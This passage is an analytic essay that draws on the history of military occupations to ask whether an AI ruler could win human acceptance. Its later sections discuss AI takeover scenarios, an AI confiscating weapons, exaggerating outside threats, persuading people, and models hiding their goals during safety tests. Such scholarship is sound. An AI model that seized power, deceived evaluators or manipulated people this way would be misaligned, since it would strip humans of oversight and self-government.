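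Scherner and White report in *Paying for Hitler's War* that France and the Netherlands each delivered between a third and a half of their industrial output to Germany. By 1943 half the French workforce worked for the German war effort. Foreign countries covered about a quarter to a third of Germany's war costs. People hid some production from the Germans, including perhaps 20–25 per cent of Dutch farm output, but Scherner and White don't think this hindered the occupiers much.

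Denmark delivered only about a tenth of its output to Germany. Wartime figures that a British minister gave to parliament, printed in Time, also work out to less for Denmark, at about $32 a year per person, compared with $97 in France and $108 in Norway. Wartime exchange rates make these comparisons rough. Germany chose to treat Denmark gently while the Danish government cooperated, so the low Danish figure partly reflects German restraint.

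Liberman estimates that a conquered industrial country is worth about half as much as a committed ally. For example, if Germany spent 60 per cent of its own output on the war and took 30 per cent of a conquered country's output, the conquered economy would contribute half as much to the war effort as a German economy of the same size.

Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, points out a selection problem. Liberman can only study countries that were conquered. France surrendered after six weeks, and whatever made it give up so quickly may also have made it easier to govern. Germany might have found Britain much harder to police.

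### Belgium and the Ruhr

Liberman found that conquest was unprofitable in Belgium during the First World War and in the first phase of the French and Belgian occupation of the Ruhr, Germany's main coal and steel region. He attributed both failures to the occupiers' lack of ruthlessness.

Germany held most of Belgium from 1914 to 1918 and charged it 40 million francs a month, later 60 million. But many railwaymen and factory workers refused to work for the Germans, and hundreds of thousands of people were unemployed. A relief commission run by the American engineer Herbert Hoover kept them from starving by importing food that Germany had agreed not to seize. In late 1916 Germany began deporting Belgian workers, about 120,000 of them, roughly half to Germany and the rest to areas behind the front. After an international outcry it stopped the deportations to Germany within months.

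In the Second World War, by contrast, Belgian mines and steelworks kept producing for Germany. One explanation is that the occupiers were more ruthless. Another is that Belgian businessmen remembered the deportations and dismantled factories of the previous war, and decided that limited cooperation would harm the country less than refusal.

French and Belgian troops entered the Ruhr in January 1923 after Germany fell behind on its reparations. The German government told residents not to cooperate and printed money to pay those who stopped work. France had to bring in its own staff to run the railways, and at first it received less coal than before the invasion. It expelled around 140,000 officials, railwaymen and family members from the occupied territory, and its troops killed more than a hundred civilians, including thirteen workers at the Krupp factory in Essen.

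Passive resistance cost Germany even more. The government was paying idle workers while losing the taxes and coal from its richest industrial region, and the mark, already weak, became worthless. The government called off the resistance in September 1923. The mine owners then agreed to deliver coal to the occupiers, and the occupation became profitable. The historian Sally Marks put its eventual net receipts at nearly 900 million gold marks.

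One explanation for these cases is that people who refused to work had outside support. Hoover's commission fed the Belgians and Berlin paid the Ruhr miners, so neither occupier could fully use the threat of hunger. German resistance in the Ruhr's mines and railways in effect depended on outlasting France financially, and Germany ran out of money first. Ruthlessness is a less testable explanation, because anyone can say after a failure that the occupier should have been harsher. France was not gentle in the Ruhr.

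### The Soviet bloc

The Soviet Union dominated Eastern Europe for more than forty years after 1945. Local communist governments did most of the policing. By 1989 the East German secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff and perhaps 180,000 informers in a country of 16.4 million, or roughly one employee or informer for every sixty people. Soviet troops intervened on a large scale only three times, and Liberman takes this as evidence that the cost of control was low.

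Brooks replies that people may have stayed quiet because the troops were already there. He also doubts that the Soviet empire made a profit. The Soviets took a lot from East Germany just after the war but little from the other countries. Later they subsidised their allies, and in 1988 a report that the subsidy was $17 billion a year shocked the Soviet premier. One estimate put the cost of the whole empire as high as 3 per cent of Soviet national product in 1980. About 64 per cent of that, or 1.9 per cent of national product, went to Eastern Europe.

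Liberman counts the Eastern European states' military spending as a benefit to the Soviet Union that outweighed Soviet subsidies. But those armies' loyalty was doubtful, since Soviet generals could not know whether East German soldiers would shoot at West Germans, or whether Czechoslovak soldiers would fight for the country that had invaded theirs in 1968. Brooks's argument is stronger, though Liberman acknowledged that newly opened archives might change his own conclusion.

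In 1989 the Soviet Union still had more than half a million soldiers in Eastern Europe, but its leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had made it increasingly clear that he would not use them to save communist governments. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched in Leipzig, and the police held back. A month later the Berlin Wall opened, and by the end of the year communist rule was collapsing across the region.

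In the model above, *K* had fallen towards zero, so even cautious people could join in. Most of them had presumably disliked the system for years. Cost also affected Moscow's decision, and Brooks calls the burden of the empire a principal reason for giving it up. An unprofitable coercive occupation can therefore weaken the occupier's own willingness to use force.

### The insurgencies in Lithuania and western Ukraine

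The Soviet Union faced much fiercer resistance in the territories it annexed. These annexations are not occupations as defined here, because the Soviet Union claimed the land permanently, but they are a good test of whether a ruthless state can defeat a popular nationalist revolt.

When the Red Army returned in 1944, tens of thousands of people took to the forests. Lithuania had about 30,000 partisans at their peak in 1945, more than one for every hundred inhabitants. The Ukrainian Insurgent Army had perhaps 25,000 to 40,000 fighters at its height, and there were smaller groups in Estonia and Latvia.

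Soviet troops searched the forests for insurgents while the secret police built networks of informers in the villages. The Soviet authorities also offered amnesties, deported insurgents' families, and sent captured partisans out in fake guerrilla bands to find the real ones. According to Soviet records for western Ukraine, the security forces killed about 153,000 people between 1944 and 1952, arrested 134,000, and deported more than 200,000. Many of the dead were probably unarmed.

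Under Liberman's argument, farmers should be hard to coerce because they control their own food. The Soviets dealt with this by taking the farms. In March 1949 they deported more than 90,000 people from Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania within a few days, and frightened neighbours rushed to join collective farms. In Estonia, the share of farms in collectives rose from under a tenth to nearly two-thirds in about a month. Officials now counted the villagers' food, and villagers had much less to spare for the partisans.

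Organised resistance had mostly ended by 1953, so the Soviet campaign worked, but it took most of a decade. Few governments would be willing or able to fight that way. The campaign's success doesn't show that killing civilians generally defeats insurgents, because the Soviets also used informers, amnesties and control of food.

The Soviet victory over the partisans did not lead people in the Baltic republics to accept Soviet rule. On 23 August 1989, once protest had become fairly safe, up to two million people formed a human chain across the three republics, which had about eight million inhabitants. In January 1991 Soviet forces killed fourteen civilians in Vilnius, the Lithuanian capital, but the Soviet government did not follow up with a full crackdown. The next month more than 90 per cent of Lithuanian voters, many of them born after the partisan war, supported independence.

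### Russian-held Ukraine since 2022

Russia has used some of the same methods in the territory it seized after invading Ukraine in February 2022. It declared in September of that year that it had annexed four regions. Russia does not regard itself as an occupier, but the UN and most states treat the territory as occupied.

In the first weeks of the Russian occupation, crowds in Kherson and Melitopol confronted soldiers, who used tear gas, stun grenades and gunfire. Russian forces also abducted local officials, journalists and activists. People decided that protest was dangerous, and the large demonstrations soon stopped. The UN human rights office documented 864 arbitrary detentions by Russia up to May 2023. It interviewed 178 of the detainees, whom it could not select at random, and more than nine in ten described torture or other ill-treatment.

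Kherson offers a rare check on whether this quiet meant consent. In September 2022 Russian officials held a vote there, sending poll workers from door to door with armed escorts, and announced that 87 per cent had chosen to join Russia. Ukrainian troops retook the city on 11 November, and cheering crowds met them. Some supporters of Russia had left with the retreating army, so the crowds were not an exact measure of opinion, but they are hard to reconcile with the official result.

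Elsewhere Russia made people depend on it. Residents increasingly needed a Russian passport to draw a pension, get ordinary medical care or keep their property. In March 2025 Russia's interior minister said that his officials had issued about 3.5 million passports in the four regions. Because residents needed the passports, that figure is weak evidence of how many wanted to be Russian. A decree the same month required Ukrainians without Russian papers to regularise their status or leave by 10 September. The authorities also classed homes whose owners had fled as ownerless and took them over.

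Saboteurs damaged railways and assassinated officials, but through 2025 no insurgency seriously threatened Russian control behind the front. Fear partly explains this, but millions of people had fled, including many of those most likely to resist, and some who remained supported Russia. The territory was also full of soldiers because the war was still going on.

By late 2025, Russia had gained little economically from its conquest. The fighting had wrecked Mariupol's steelworks, and that summer many people in Donetsk had running water only every few days. The Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, the largest in Europe, had generated no power for the grid since September 2022. The war was the main reason for the shutdown, but many of the plant's staff had also left rather than work for the Russian operator. Russia wanted the land for strategic and nationalist reasons, so it may be content to hold it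 at a loss.

### How many soldiers does it take?

The best-known rule is that stabilising a territory takes 20 troops for every 1,000 inhabitants. The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency* (2016) traces it to James Quinlivan, an analyst at the American research organisation RAND. Iraq, with about 25 million people in 2003, would have needed 500,000 troops under this rule, more than three times as many as the coalition had there in 2004.

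The rule is stated more firmly than the findings in the original article. In *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (1995), Quinlivan gave examples ranging from about 2 to 20 troops per 1,000 people and called them "suggestive rather than definitive". McGrath later collected figures for the American occupations of Germany, Austria and Japan in *Troop Density*. The table divides troops by population, and its Haitian and Soviet figures are approximate.

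| Territory and date | Troops | Population | Per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American zone of Germany, May 1945 | 1,622,000 | 19.0 million | 85 |
| American zone of Germany, July 1946 | 299,264 | 19.0 million | 15.8 |
| American zone of Germany, June 1947 | 105,879 | 19.0 million | 5.6 |
| American zone of Austria, June 1947 | 11,345 | 1.3 million | 8.7 |
| Japan, December 1945 | 354,675 | 72.1 million | 4.9 |
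| Japan, August 1946 | 192,236 | 72.1 million | 2.7 |
| Haiti, 1915 | 2,000 | 2 million | 1 |
| Malaya, 1952 (including local forces) | 111,100 | 5.5 million | 20.2 |
| Iraq, 2004 | 150,000 | 25 million | 6 |
| East Germany, 1980s (Soviet troops) | 380,000 | 16.5 million | 23 |
| Poland, 1980s (Soviet troops) | 40,000 | 37 million | 1.1 |

McGrath gives 6.2 troops per 1,000 inhabitants for Germany in 1947, but his total of 117,224 troops includes the 11,345 in Austria. The May 1945 figure counts troops who had come to defeat Germany, most of whom were waiting to go home or to the Pacific, so it does not reflect a decision about how large the garrison should be.

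By 1947 a special police force, the Constabulary, did most of the routine security work in the American zone. At its largest it had 33,076 men, or 1.7 per 1,000 inhabitants, which is fewer than the 2.3 police officers per 1,000 that Quinlivan gives for the United States in the 1990s.

*America's Role in Nation-Building* (Dobbins, McGinn and colleagues, 2003) argues that large forces meet less resistance. American troops suffered no combat deaths after the fighting ended in Germany, Japan, Bosnia and Kosovo. Bosnia and Kosovo began with nearly 20 soldiers per 1,000 inhabitants. Afghanistan had 0.2 per 1,000 and 30 American combat deaths by 2003. Haiti, where the Americans intervened again in 1994, had 3.5 per 1,000 and four deaths.

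Japan does not fit this pattern well, because the occupying garrison was small and nobody attacked it. *America's Role in Nation-Building* attributes this partly to the cooperation of Japan's existing leaders and partly to a population that the war had "effectively beaten into submission". The second reason would imply acquiescence rather than the gratitude Yoshida described.

Pooling all these cases can mislead. An analysis published by the U.S. Army sorts the fifteen operations that Quinlivan and McGrath studied into three peaceful postwar occupations, six counterinsurgencies and six peacekeeping or similar missions. Troop numbers that are more than enough for a peaceful occupation may be far too low for a counterinsurgency. It is also uncertain whether troop numbers affect the level of violence or respond to it, since commanders send more soldiers where they expect trouble and withdraw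 them where there is none.

A small garrison doesn't prove that people accept an occupation, because an occupier can hold a frightened country with about as few troops as a friendly one if local forces do the coercing. Poland had fewer Soviet soldiers per head than Japan had American ones, but in 1981 Poland's own army and police crushed Solidarity, a trade union movement with around ten million members.

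### Is conquest getting less profitable?

Most of Liberman's evidence comes from economies based on mining and manufacturing. Brooks argues that the most advanced economies have since become less rewarding to conquer, even if nobody resists.

One reason is that much of their wealth now lies in what people know. A conqueror can ship a lathe home, but a modern machine may be of little use without the workers trained on it. Some of the most skilled people may also escape, though Brooks does not rely heavily on this because a ruthless invader can close the borders.

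Investment is a bigger problem, because new products are risky and few people will fund them if the ruler might confiscate the proceeds. A foreign conqueror faces no elections or courts in the territory, so its promise not to confiscate is hard to believe. The same commitment problem makes people doubt an occupier's promise to leave. The conqueror could invest its own money, but that would leave less for its economy at home.

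Firms now also spread production across several countries and depend on foreign partners, so an occupier that captures a factory doesn't secure the parts the factory needs from abroad.

Some scholars add that a modern economy needs computers, photocopiers and foreign contacts, which also help people organise. Liberman answers that the same technology helps the police at least as much, through cameras, microphones and databases. Russia's control of phone networks and official databases in occupied Ukraine fits his 1996 prediction well.

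Brooks says that none of his arguments is decisive alone. His case is plausible but mostly deductive, and nobody has conquered a rich knowledge-based economy since he wrote. It also concerns profit, and a ruler who wants obedience more than innovation might accept a poorer territory.

Alex Danchev makes a broader objection in *Vassals can be good for you* (Times Higher Education, 1996). He thinks Liberman defines profit too narrowly, because Germany and Japan provoked coalitions that destroyed them, and Soviet control of Eastern Europe helped to create NATO. Liberman acknowledges these costs but excludes them from his accounts. That is reasonable for judging whether a population can throw off a ruthless occupier by itself, but much less so for advising a government that is considering an invasion.

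Liberman's evidence on the narrower question is strong. Allied armies ended German rule in Western Europe, and the Soviet bloc fell after Moscow was no longer willing to use force. Liberman also writes that if the German army had stayed loyal and brutal and the Allies had not come, "occupied Europe might still be working for the Nazis today". This claim goes well beyond his evidence. German rule in the west lasted only about four years, and for much of that time people had reason to hope for an Allied landing. Waiting was sensible, and we don't know what they would have done without that hope.

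### What force can obtain

An occupier can coerce people most easily when it can measure what they produce. Germany extracted large amounts of coal, taxes and factory labor from France, all of which are easy to count. Occupiers can also use force to recruit collaborators and informers, as the Soviets did in Lithuania, but people who inform out of fear or for money have reasons to invent information.

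Force works less well where people have to use their own judgement. A frightened engineer will turn up for work, but his manager can't easily tell whether he has kept a good idea to himself. Conscripts will put on a uniform, but their commanders may not find out which side they will shoot at until a war starts. Fear also makes the occupier's information about its own position less reliable. In Kherson, for example, people had little reason to tell an armed visitor that they were voting against Russia.

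People who obey an occupier out of fear may stop obeying when its troops leave. The Soviet Union avoided this problem in North Korea by leaving behind a dictatorship with its own army and police, which continued the coercion after Soviet troops withdrew in 1948. The communist governments of Eastern Europe also had armies and police, but most collapsed within months of losing Moscow's protection.

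## Whether an AI ruler could gain human acceptance

AI rule means that AI systems hold final political power over a large surviving human population. Nothing like it exists yet. Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* mentions that Albania's government has appointed a chatbot called Diella as a minister, but the people who appointed Diella can remove it, which nobody could do under AI rule.

The idea of an AI ruler assumes that the AI has some reason to keep humans alive and govern them. Bales (2024) considers two reasons in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*. The AI might want human labour, or it might want to stop people from shutting it down or building a competitor. Both reasons apply only in what he calls a "Goldilocks zone" of ability. A weak AI could not take power, while a very strong one could do all the work itself and would have little to fear from humans. The very strong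 AI might ignore humans or take the resources they need to live, but it would not need to govern them. Bales isn't sure that the zone exists, since any AI able to control humans may already be too capable to need them.

An AI might also govern humans because it cares about them. Bales mostly sets this possibility aside because he asks what would happen if AI systems sought power without such concern. He doesn't predict that they will, and he guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably.

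### How far AI rule resembles an occupation

Edelstein's definition of occupation fits AI rule badly because it covers only foreign states that intend to leave. An AI has no homeland to return to, may run on computers in the same cities as the people it governs, and may not intend to give up power. Such rule would be closer to annexation or colonial rule. Benvenisti's legal definition fits a little better because it doesn't require an intention to leave, but it would not cover an AI if an elected government had willingly handed it power.

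This difference weakens any inference from occupations to AI. Resistance can drive out an occupier whose voters get tired of paying for the occupation, but an AI has no voters and may have nowhere to withdraw to. The occupiers in the datasets were also all humans, who need food and sleep and can change their minds about a war. Applying Edelstein's conditions to AI is therefore extrapolation. It can show what would have to be true for an AI ruler to win acceptance, but not how likely that is.

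One scenario that Bales mentions in a footnote does closely resemble a security occupation. An AI might disempower humans while they are still dangerous to it, then leave them alone once it has become too strong for them to threaten.

### Finding a common enemy

A shared threat would help an AI ruler gain acceptance only if humans and the AI both feared some third party more than each other. Humans would also have to believe the AI's warnings, and the AI would have to be able to protect them.

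The most plausible third party is another AI. Bales argues that an AI competing with others for power might avoid force because its victims may be able to ally with its rivals. The same rivalry could give an AI ruler and its human subjects a common enemy. If one AI governed Europe and a more brutal one governed Asia, Europeans might feel about their own ruler roughly as West Berliners felt about the Americans during the blockade.

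This only works if the rival is outside the territory, since internal threats have rarely helped occupations succeed. If one group of AI systems governed the whole world, any challenger would come from within, and people would probably disagree about it because some would hope the challenger would treat them better.

A pandemic or an asteroid could threaten everyone without dividing them in this way. But an AI can't catch a disease, so it would share people's fear of a pandemic only if it needed or cared about humans. People could also accept a vaccine from it without accepting its rule. Any support it gained could fade when the emergency ended, as support for keeping the occupying troops fell in the American zone of Germany once the Berlin blockade was over.

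Mathewson's objection to Edelstein also applies to an AI ruler. Like an occupier, an AI would have to offer protection that outweighed the threat it posed itself. An AI that had just taken power by force would start in the same position as the Soviet army in eastern Austria, where people already lived under the power they had most reason to fear.

People might also find it hard to check an AI ruler's warning about an outside threat. Germans did not have to take the Americans' word about the Soviet Union, because millions of refugees had seen Soviet rule for themselves. Under AI rule, the news reports, satellite pictures and translations that people would use to check a claim might all come from the ruler's own systems.

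People also seem bad at noticing when an AI tells them something false. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and whether listeners felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. The experiments used short chats about British policy, and people who lived with an alleged enemy for years would have much longer to become suspicious. Still, an AI that wanted to exaggerate a danger would have an easier job than the British had in Egypt or the Americans had in South Korea, where people had few reasons of their own to believe the warnings.

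Rival AI systems could partly check an AI ruler's claims about threats. If two systems hostile to each other reported the same attack, that would be better evidence than a report from either one alone, provided they weren't colluding. Refugees and independent journalists would help too. The shared threat condition is therefore easiest to meet in a divided world where people can still cross borders and compare rulers, and hardest where a single AI controls everything.

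### Who would punish a broken promise?

An AI might promise to return power to humans after an emergency, or once they met certain conditions. As with an occupier, people would have good reason to believe the promise only if breaking it would leave the AI worse off than keeping it. Parliaments, allies and local armies have put pressure on occupiers to keep such promises, but an AI ruler may face no such pressure.

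Humans might be able to punish an AI ruler themselves. Bales suggests that even a selfish AI might decide that taking all of Earth's resources wasn't worth the risk if humans had sufficiently destructive weapons and could still use them after being attacked. But he also says an AI could protect itself by restricting human access to a few dangerous technologies. An AI ruler would therefore have a strong reason to confiscate the weapons that would make its promise believable.

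According to Bales, a group of AI systems might also set up institutions that limit what any member can do to humans, particularly if some members care about human welfare. This resembles a multilateral occupation, in which the partners object if one of them tries to stay. But the ability to make binding agreements could also hurt humans. Bales points out that a coalition of AI systems might sign a contract to seize control together.

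### Legal bargains between humans and AIs

Law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein have a more detailed proposal. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that capable AI systems should have the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, as corporations do. They start with a game in which humans and an AI with different goals each decide whether to attack the other. An attack here means an attempt to disempower the other side permanently, such as by shutting the AI down. These are the payoffs in their example:

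| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 |

Humans and the AI are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get a payoff of 1,000 each when they could have had 3,000. A peace treaty wouldn't solve this, because if one side broke it, nobody would be left to enforce it. Threatening the AI with penalties doesn't help either, since it already expects humans to shut it down.

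Salib and Goldstein's answer is many small trades. For example, humans might give the AI computing power in exchange for a cancer cure. Each trade is small enough for a court to enforce and makes both sides a little richer. If trade is worth an extra 250 a year to each side, and both expect it to last more than eight years, peace is worth more to each than the 5,000 that a successful surprise attack would bring. In this simplified version, however, attacking is still the best response to an attack, so each side also has to believe that the other will keep the peace.

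The proposal is meant to prevent a conflict, and it would be much less useful after one side had won. A contract needs a court that both sides obey, and an AI with final political power could overrule any court. It might still keep its bargains with humans so that it could go on trading with them, but that reason would weaken if its abilities grew and it needed less from them. It would then have less and less to lose by breaking its promises, whereas an occupier that wants people to trust it needs to keep having a lot to lose.

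Salib and Goldstein also model a case in which humans, as the stronger side, promise AIs that they will avoid only the worst kinds of mistreatment, such as deletion. An AI then gets 1,500 for obeying, compared with 1,000 from a war, and humans get 3,500 by exploiting it. They consider such promises unreliable because humans could not credibly commit to keeping them as AI improved. They also find that a moderate change in the payoffs can make the arrangement impossible. The arrangement must give the AI more than 1,000 and humans more than 3,000, so it would fail if a successful one-sided attack were worth 3,999 and that sum had to be divided between them.

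The model works the same way if the AI is the stronger side. Humans would acquiesce because rebellion would be worse, while the AI took most of the benefits. Their acquiescence would last only as long as the AI found it convenient to keep its promise.

### Could software prove that it will keep its word?

An AI might be able to make promises that no human government could, because people might be able to inspect its code. Nobody could check in this way whether Gladstone meant to leave Egypt. Game theorists have shown that two programs that can read each other's code can cooperate even in a single prisoner's dilemma, because each can be written to cooperate only with a program that will do the same.

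People may not be able to verify an AI ruler's promise by reading its code. Current AI systems are enormous collections of numbers, and researchers can't reliably work out from those numbers what a system will do in a new situation. Testing a system's behaviour isn't enough, because it may behave differently when it knows it is being tested. Salib and Goldstein cite experiments in which existing models hid their goals during safety evaluations. Even if people could read the code perfectly, they would have to know that the AI was running that code and would not later change it or build a successor not bound by the promise. An AI ruler would control the computers, so people would have to rely on its cooperation to check all this.

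A more practical approach would be to hand over power in steps, as the western Allies did in Germany. The steps would count most if they gave humans something the AI could not easily take back. Control of the police might count for little if the AI had better weapons, but physical control of its electricity supply or the factories that make its chips could count for much more, provided it had no hidden alternatives. The AI would not have to be fully readable for this to work, as long as it depended on something humans could control.

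It is also unclear what leaving would mean. An AI could give up its formal power but remain an adviser that everyone depended on, which might give humans about as much independence as Cuba had under the Platt amendment. Bales describes a more complete departure, in which humans keep most of Earth's resources while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way. Humans could then run their own societies, but he still counts this as a kind of disempowerment because they would have no say over the rest of the galaxy.

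### Would people trust an AI to govern fairly?

An AI belongs to no tribe or religion, so it might seem to have the outsider's advantage that Hechter describes. It might also be very good at administration. Surveys provide some evidence of whether people would value these qualities, although the survey questions were about AI that works under human governments.

Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a survey of 5,154 adults in July 2026. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 American citizens in the spring how much they trusted AI to make certain kinds of decisions. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* covers more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) summarises two other surveys.

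| Source | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rutgers | Should AI have the final say on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or medical priority? | Fewer than 10% say yes |
| Rutgers | Should AI have no role at all in these decisions? | 45–54% say yes |
| YouGov | Do you trust AI to make unbiased decisions? | 32% a great deal or a fair amount, 56% not much or not at all |
| YouGov | Do you trust AI to make ethical decisions? | 23% a great deal or a fair amount, 64% not much or not at all |
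| Collective Intelligence Project | Would AI make better decisions for you than your government representatives? | 38% say yes |
| *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* | Should AI make important decisions about running the country? | 25% in favour |
| *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* | Should AI have 25% of the weight in decisions, and politicians 75%? | More than 60% approve |

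Approval seems to fall as survey questions give the AI more power, though the samples differ too much for an exact comparison. Experiments suggest the same. In a 2020 German experiment described in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), people considered fully autonomous AI decisions illegitimate but were more willing to accept AI that supported human officials. An AI ruler would have the kind of power that people seem least willing to accept.

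Some other surveys are much more favourable to AI. According to the Collective Intelligence Project, 58 per cent of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. Project Liberty reports that in the same survey 58 per cent trust their chatbot to act in their interests and 28 per cent trust elected officials to do so, which doesn't show how many individuals trust the chatbot more. Interaksyon's *Could AI replace politicians?* (2026) cites a 2021 poll in which a majority of Europeans said they would like AI to replace at least some of their politicians.

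People judge a ruler against the alternatives, so distrust of politicians could help an AI ruler a lot. But people who tell a pollster that a chatbot would do better than their member of parliament can still vote the member out and close the chatbot. They might not accept an AI ruler they couldn't remove. In the Collective Intelligence Project's surveys, only about 34 per cent of people trust AI companies, while 55 per cent trust chatbots. An AI ruler would lose its claim to be a neutral outsider if people thought it served the company that built it.

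Partisanship could undermine that claim too. In late 2024, 56 per cent of Democrats and 45 per cent of Republicans told the Rutgers researchers that they had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By the summer of 2026, it was 44 per cent of Democrats and 56 per cent of Republicans, though the overall figure stayed at 46 per cent. If the parties' views of AI can change this quickly in a country it doesn't govern, an AI that had to decide who pays more tax would struggle to look neutral for long.

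Governing well may not be enough for an AI ruler to gain acceptance either. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that most Americans would want a human involved in reading medical scans even if AI were proven to be more accurate. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) describes an experiment with 1,201 people in Britain on the use of AI in taxation, welfare and policing. Hearing about gains in efficiency raised people's trust in government but made them feel less in control. Emphasising the risks, such as officials becoming dependent on systems they couldn't check, sharply reduced both trust and the feeling of control. Many Iraqis in 2004 similarly wanted foreign troops to leave even though they expected to be less safe without them.

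These attitudes could change with experience. Germans gave the American occupiers more credit as conditions improved, and nobody has yet lived under an AI government that works well. But an AI ruler would have to overcome a strong preference for human control, which has persisted even as AI use has spread rapidly. Rutgers found that 72 per cent of Americans had used a major AI tool by mid-2026, up from 50 per cent in late 2024, but very few of them wanted AI to make decisions alone.

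### Abundance without control

An AI ruler might be able to make everyone much richer than they are today. Prosperity probably helped West Germans accept their new institutions in the long run, so it could also help people accept an AI ruler. However, West Germans had jobs, property and elections, and they could reasonably see the recovery as partly their own work.

Under AI rule, people might instead receive an income from a system they didn't control and that didn't need their labour. Afghanistan is perhaps a closer comparison. Foreign spending raised incomes there for a time, but few Afghans became loyal to the government the money supported. The comparison is still rough, because Afghanistan was poor and at war, and much of the money went to corrupt officials, whereas an AI might distribute it fairly.

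There is some evidence that people dislike the idea of AI doing their work, however it affects their incomes. *Perceiving AI as labor replacing reduces democratic legitimacy* (2026) reports experiments with about 1,200 people each in Britain and the United States. Those who read that AI would replace labour said their trust in democracy had eroded more than those who read that it would create jobs, and they were less willing to engage politically with AI's future development. People who withdraw from politics are easy to govern, and a ruler could mistake their resignation for approval.

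Suspicion about who benefits from AI would also make an AI ruler harder to accept. Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026) found in a poll of 1,000 Americans that about 63 per cent thought AI mainly benefited wealthy investors and big corporations.

Salib and Goldstein are more optimistic about human labour. They argue that comparative advantage may leave people with something to sell even if AI becomes better at everything. Suppose that an AI can produce either 100 units of research or 10 units of childcare in an hour, while a human can produce 1 unit of either. The AI gives up 10 units of research for each unit of childcare it produces, while the human gives up only 1, so both can gain if the human looks after the children in exchange for research from the AI. People would then earn an income and have some bargaining power.

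But comparative advantage guarantees only that some trade is worth making, not that people can live on the proceeds, particularly if the land and energy that keep a person alive could run more AI instead. If they couldn't, they would depend on the ruler's generosity. Abundance could easily keep them quiet, since few people want to riot against whoever feeds them, but it would give them little reason to prefer AI rule to governing themselves and being slightly poorer.

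### Persuading people to accept

An AI ruler could also try to persuade people to accept it. Hackenburg and colleagues tested how well AI persuades people in text conversations, publishing their results in June 2026 and adding a follow-up later. In the first three of their four experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, chatted with either an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The conversations typically took about 14 minutes, and the researchers didn't tell people whether their partner was an AI or a human.

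The elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, chose the issues themselves, and could win prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how many points each group moved opinion relative to a chat on a neutral topic, and how much further the AI moved it.

| Human persuaders | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
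| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48 per cent of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34 per cent for the human groups. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by about 21p, and professional canvassers raised it by about 7p.

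The AI seems to have won because it wrote much more. Its replies averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers made it write at human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones.

At a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. A single conversation would therefore do little to make someone accept a government for life. But a ruler could talk to everybody every day, and nobody knows whether repeated conversations would have a larger effect. The study's volunteers were also paid to chat with a stranger about ordinary policies, whereas someone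 who had just lost the right to vote might not want to listen.

If persuasion did work, it's not obvious whether it would produce acceptance. Acceptance only requires people to judge that the ruler is better than the alternatives for now, however they reach that judgement. On that reading, someone persuaded by an AI accepts it as much as anyone else does, and will probably be just as willing to help it. The Americans used plenty of propaganda in Germany, and it would be strange to say that no German who heard it could really have accepted them.

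*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) bases political legitimacy on informed consent, which is a higher standard than acceptance. The paper argues that handing decisions to AI could not provide the necessary guarantees, even if the AI tracked people's wishes closely. Information matters for acceptance too, because people who have heard only false accounts of the alternatives have not really compared them with the ruler.

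One way to tell whether people approve of an AI ruler because of how it governs or because it has persuaded them would be to see whether their approval responds to events. German support for the occupation rose and fell with food supplies and the Soviet threat. If approval of an AI ruler stayed the same while people's lives got worse and better alternatives appeared, its persuasion would probably be the reason. Someone independent would have to measure approval, though. Even West Berliners answered some questions differently when the interviewers said they worked for the Americans, and an AI that ran its own opinion polls could never be sure people were being honest.

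### Is accepted AI rule still disempowerment?

Bales distinguishes three ways AI could disempower humans. In domination, it has illegitimate power over them. In incapacitation, they lose the ability to build good lives, for example because they can't get food or shelter. In disenfranchisement, humanity loses its influence over how civilisation develops. An AI that kept people free, healthy and rich could avoid incapacitating them while still disenfranchising them completely.

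Whether human acceptance would keep an AI ruler from dominating people depends on what makes power legitimate. Bales gives the example of a basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where. This gives the coach power over the players but doesn't disempower them, because they consent and the coach uses the power for their benefit. An AI that governed for its own purposes would not meet the second condition, even if everyone were happy with it. Some philosophers hold that it is enough for power to benefit people, whatever the ruler's motive. On that view, an accepted and generous AI might not be dominating anyone.

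People who accepted AI rule as the best option available might later change their minds, as many Germans did about the American occupiers within a year. Their earlier acceptance would do them little good if they couldn't withdraw it. Bales adds that an AI could shape what people want so that they steer civilisation toward the AI's goals. He doesn't class this as disenfranchisement, because people would still be making the decisions, but he thinks it raises similar concerns. A persuasive enough AI could win every election and so stay in power without breaking a promise to leave if it lost.

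## Whether an AI ruler could do without acceptance

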